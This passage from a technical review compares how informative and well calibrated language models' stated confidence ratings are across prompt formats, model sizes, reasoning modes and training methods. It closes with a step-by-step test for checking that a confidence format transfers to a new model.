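| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.721 | 0.744 |
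| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.1% | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Weak models account for most of the hedging score's advantage over the written number. They often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge gave those replies low confidence. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the hedging score looked good partly because it detected broken replies, as Tao and colleagues point out. Among models that got at least 75% of the questions right, the written number matched or beat the hedging score in more than half the cases.

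The judge's input also included the question and the explanation, so its score may partly reflect how persuasive the reasoning was. The researchers checked that the judge ranks phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubtful" sensibly, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the reasoning on the score.

A model's family doesn't reliably predict which format works better for it. All five Gemini models did better with hedging, but Grok 2 did better with hedging (0.712 against 0.670) and Grok 3 with numbers. GPT-4.1 nano did much better with hedging (0.781 against 0.712), but GPT-4.1 mini did not. Models with a high AUROC on one of the three scores also didn't reliably have one on the others.

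### Size, post-training and reasoning

The effect of size and training is easier to see in the Qwen3 series, because its models share a design. These figures are for the confidence number the models write.

| Size | AUROC: base | AUROC: tuned | AUROC: reasoning | ECE: base | ECE: tuned | ECE: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.501 | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.711 | 0.663 | 0.556 |
| 1.7B | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.249 |
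| 4B | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.165 |
| 8B | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.073 |
| 14B | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.750 | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.096 |

Discrimination improved with model size up to about 4 or 8 billion parameters and then leveled off. A pilot on a very small model is therefore weak evidence about a larger one.

In Qwen3, at least, post-training raised AUROC at every model size, meaning the confidence ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The studies of base and tuned models by Proskurina and by Sanz-Guerrero do not report AUROC.

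Turning on reasoning greatly lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), but it also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 84%. The paper presents the lower error as a gain that doesn't need higher accuracy. Yet if Qwen3-8B's average rating had stayed at 91 in both modes, the rise in accuracy alone would have cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 points to 7, which almost exactly matches the drop in ECE. The smaller rise in AUROC, from 0.712 to 0.764, is better evidence that the ratings themselves improved.

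Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, usually changed the results by less than 5%. For example, Qwen3-32B's AUROC fell from 0.689 to 0.672 in one quantized version. A format tested on the full model should therefore usually suit a quantized version.

### The same question put to newer models

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, gave three small commercial models the same prompt, asking them to judge whether students' conversations about math problems met a grading criterion. The majority view of three experts was the correct label for each of 2,100 decisions. After its verdict, the model answered "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certain). Decisions rated below a cutoff went to a larger model from the same company.

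| Model | Distinct ratings | AUROC | Chosen cutoff | Sent to larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 | 77 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36 | 0.757 | 80 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 | 99 | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano used almost three times as many distinct confidence values as Claude Haiku, but its ratings were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The cutoffs also don't transfer between models. Gemini's ratings averaged about 99 and varied so little that Claude's cutoff of 77 would have sent at most about 1% of Gemini's decisions to the larger model.

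Gemini's ratings seem useful for choosing which decisions to send to a larger model, though Burleigh treats them as nearly useless. Sending 13% of the smaller Gemini model's decisions to the larger one raised agreement with the experts from 0.740 to 0.783 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The larger model scored 0.810, so the system closed about 60% of the gap. Claude's system closed about half of a smaller gap, though it sent fewer decisions to the larger model. Even three distinct ratings can be useful if many of the errors receive the lowest one.

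A change to the prompt can also have opposite effects on two models. In *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With every model and prompt, average confidence was above the human reviewers' median for the same papers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 4 about 99% of the time, whereas human reviewers gave a 4 in 46% of reviews and a 3 in 33%.

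Switching from a longer prompt to a shorter one raised the share of 5s among Qwen3.5-9B's confidence ratings from 35% to 77%. For GPT-5, the same switch raised the share of 3s from 3% to 27%, so a designer who tested the shorter prompt only on GPT-5 would conclude that it reduces confidence. The study can't show which ratings were justified, because a review has no correct answer.

Advice can also go out of date within a model family. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a prompt for models that grade text. It told them that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before giving a verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calibration error on fact-checking tasks fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, and the ratings spread over more of the scale. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept their accuracy under this prompt, but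 older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave less accurate verdicts even though their confidence scores improved.

### A prompt that transferred, and what it changed

Asking for several guesses has a better record across models. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested this on SimpleQA with a score based on decisions to answer or abstain. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and abstaining earns nothing. Averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives an answer with confidence $c$ a score of

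$$U=\begin{cases}c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ c+\ln(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.05 at 95% confidence and 3.62 at 99%. At 100% the penalty would be infinite, so the software lowers the rating to 99.99%, where the penalty is 8.21. This makes the average score very sensitive to errors at the top of the scale.

The table compares a direct rating, a rating in a second call (self-reflection), and a prompt for the three most likely answers with probabilities that add up to 1.

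| Model | Direct | Self-reflection | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 |

Asking for three guesses gave the best score for all five models. Self-reflection helped GPT-4o mini greatly but made almost no difference to Phi-4, and adding it to the three guesses made every model's score worse.

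Asking for three guesses improved the score mainly by changing the overall level of the ratings. It hardly changed how well the ratings ranked the answers, as measured by the error rate among the answers kept at each cutoff. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 also makes it harder to give the first guess 100%, the rating this score penalizes most. Even with the best prompt, all five models did worse than if they had always abstained by rating every answer 0, which would give a score of 0.

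The task can matter as much as the model. GPT-4o's ECE was 3.5% on medical exam questions, where its accuracy was 91%, and 70.5% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 21%. An average confidence rating of about 92 on both tests would fit these figures, which suggests that its confidence barely changed with difficulty. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B had an average rating of 68 on trivia and 99 on grade-school math, with AUROCs of 0.700 and 0.548. The researchers expected their general findings to hold for other model sizes but tested only this one.

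### Frontier models in 2026

At least some of the strongest models now give informative confidence ratings. *ConfidenceBench* reports accuracy, ECE and Brier scores from July 2026. The last column adds the Brier score each model would get if it always gave a confidence rating equal to its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
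| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models clearly beat the constant, so their ratings carry information about which answers are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches it. The gap between the two Gemini 3.1 models is larger than most gaps between companies, and Flash-Lite was also the weakest of Burleigh's three models. A format that works on a company's flagship model needs a new test before it is used on the company's cheapest one.

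Ceilings persist in some newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines question answering by models from six companies. In the condition with buried evidence, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of them were right. The published confidence bands imply an ECE of about 0.19 and an AUROC of about 0.57, though differences within the top band could change the AUROC. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the bands. Across the models from all six companies, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, and only 15 were below 50.

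### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to give better ratings instead of looking for a better prompt. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that rewarding calibration can lower the ratings without making them more informative. They trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier-based reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise and the model still gave only a few distinct ratings. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

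The cause lies in how this kind of training works. The model writes many replies and learns from the rewards they earn, so it learns little about ratings it hardly ever writes. Before training, fewer than 5% of its ratings were below 50%. If the model writes rating $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that rating is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for the rating, $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing it and $J$ is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% almost always and 40% once in a hundred times. The push toward 40% is about 0.003. If the model wrote the two ratings equally often, it would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

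Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The base model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The researchers then select the same number of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence ratings from all the examples, but learns the reasoning only from those with correct answers.

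This extra stage widened the range of ratings that remained after reward training. On 16 sets of questions, it lowered calibration error and improved discrimination with all five reward methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar. It also worked with other confidence formats and with a small Gemma model. So training can do more than lower the ratings if the model first learns to use the rest of the scale. People who buy access to a finished model can't easily tell which kind of training it had, so they have to test its ratings directly.

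### The figures side by side

The table lists up to three results per family. ECE and AUROC depend on the task, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

| Model and task | Format | Commonest rating | AUROC | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, grading | 0–100 | | 0.857 | 0.042 | Burleigh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.069 | *ConfidenceBench* |
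| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0–100 | 95 | | 0.082 | Dai and Wang |
| GPT-5.4-nano, grading | 0–100 | | 0.757 | 0.073 | Burleigh |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried evidence | 0–100 | 90 or above | 0.57 | 0.19 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–100 | 100 | | | Dai and Wang |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grading | 0–100 | | 0.678 | 0.097 | Burleigh |
| Gemma 3 12B, peer review | 1–5 | 4 | | | Żurawicki and colleagues |
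| Grok 3, MMLU-Pro | 0–100 | | 0.790 | 0.081 | Tao and colleagues |
| Grok 3, MMLU-Pro | judged hedging | | 0.774 | 0.097 | Tao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Pro | 0–100 | | 0.776 | 0.055 | Tao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, peer review | 1–5 | 4 | | | Żurawicki and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning, MMLU-Pro | 0–100 | | 0.778 | 0.025 | Tao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, peer review | 1–5 | 4 or 5, by prompt | | | Żurawicki and colleagues |
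| LLaMA-4-Maverick, MMLU-Pro | judged hedging | | 0.752 | 0.122 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B, grade-school math | 0–100 | | 0.548 | 0.335 | Hobelsberger and colleagues |

Studies that report AUROC rarely give the most common rating, which makes it hard to distinguish a ceiling effect from ratings that are spread out but uninformative.

### A short transfer test

A test on about 500 labeled questions from the real task is enough to catch large problems. If the new model gets 80% of them right, there are 100 errors, and an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03. For a very accurate model, the designer should add harder questions of the same kind until there are about 100 errors. Tao and colleagues found that results on MMLU-Pro became stable only with half of its 12,032 questions. This doesn't show that a pilot needs 6,000, because samples drawn from a fixed set always approach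 the full set's result as they grow.

1. Run the current format and one alternative on the new model, with the same questions.
2. Count the replies that the program can't read. In the study by Tao and colleagues, this was 17% on average.
3. For each format, find the share of answers with the commonest rating, the accuracy of those answers and the AUROC. Then compare the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejecting the same share.
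4. Keep the current format unless the alternative's AUROC is higher by more than chance could explain, which at this size means roughly 0.05. Also change it if too many replies are unreadable, or if no cutoff gives the accuracy the system needs at a rejection rate it can afford.
5. Choose a new cutoff even if the format stays the same.

Correcting the level of the ratings takes less data than comparing formats. For gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 64% to about 6% with isotonic regression fitted to 50 labeled answers, and using 1,000 answers did not reduce it further. With 10 answers, the ECE was 24%. The designer should fit the correction on one part of the pilot, check it on the rest, and repeat the check whenever the provider changes the model.
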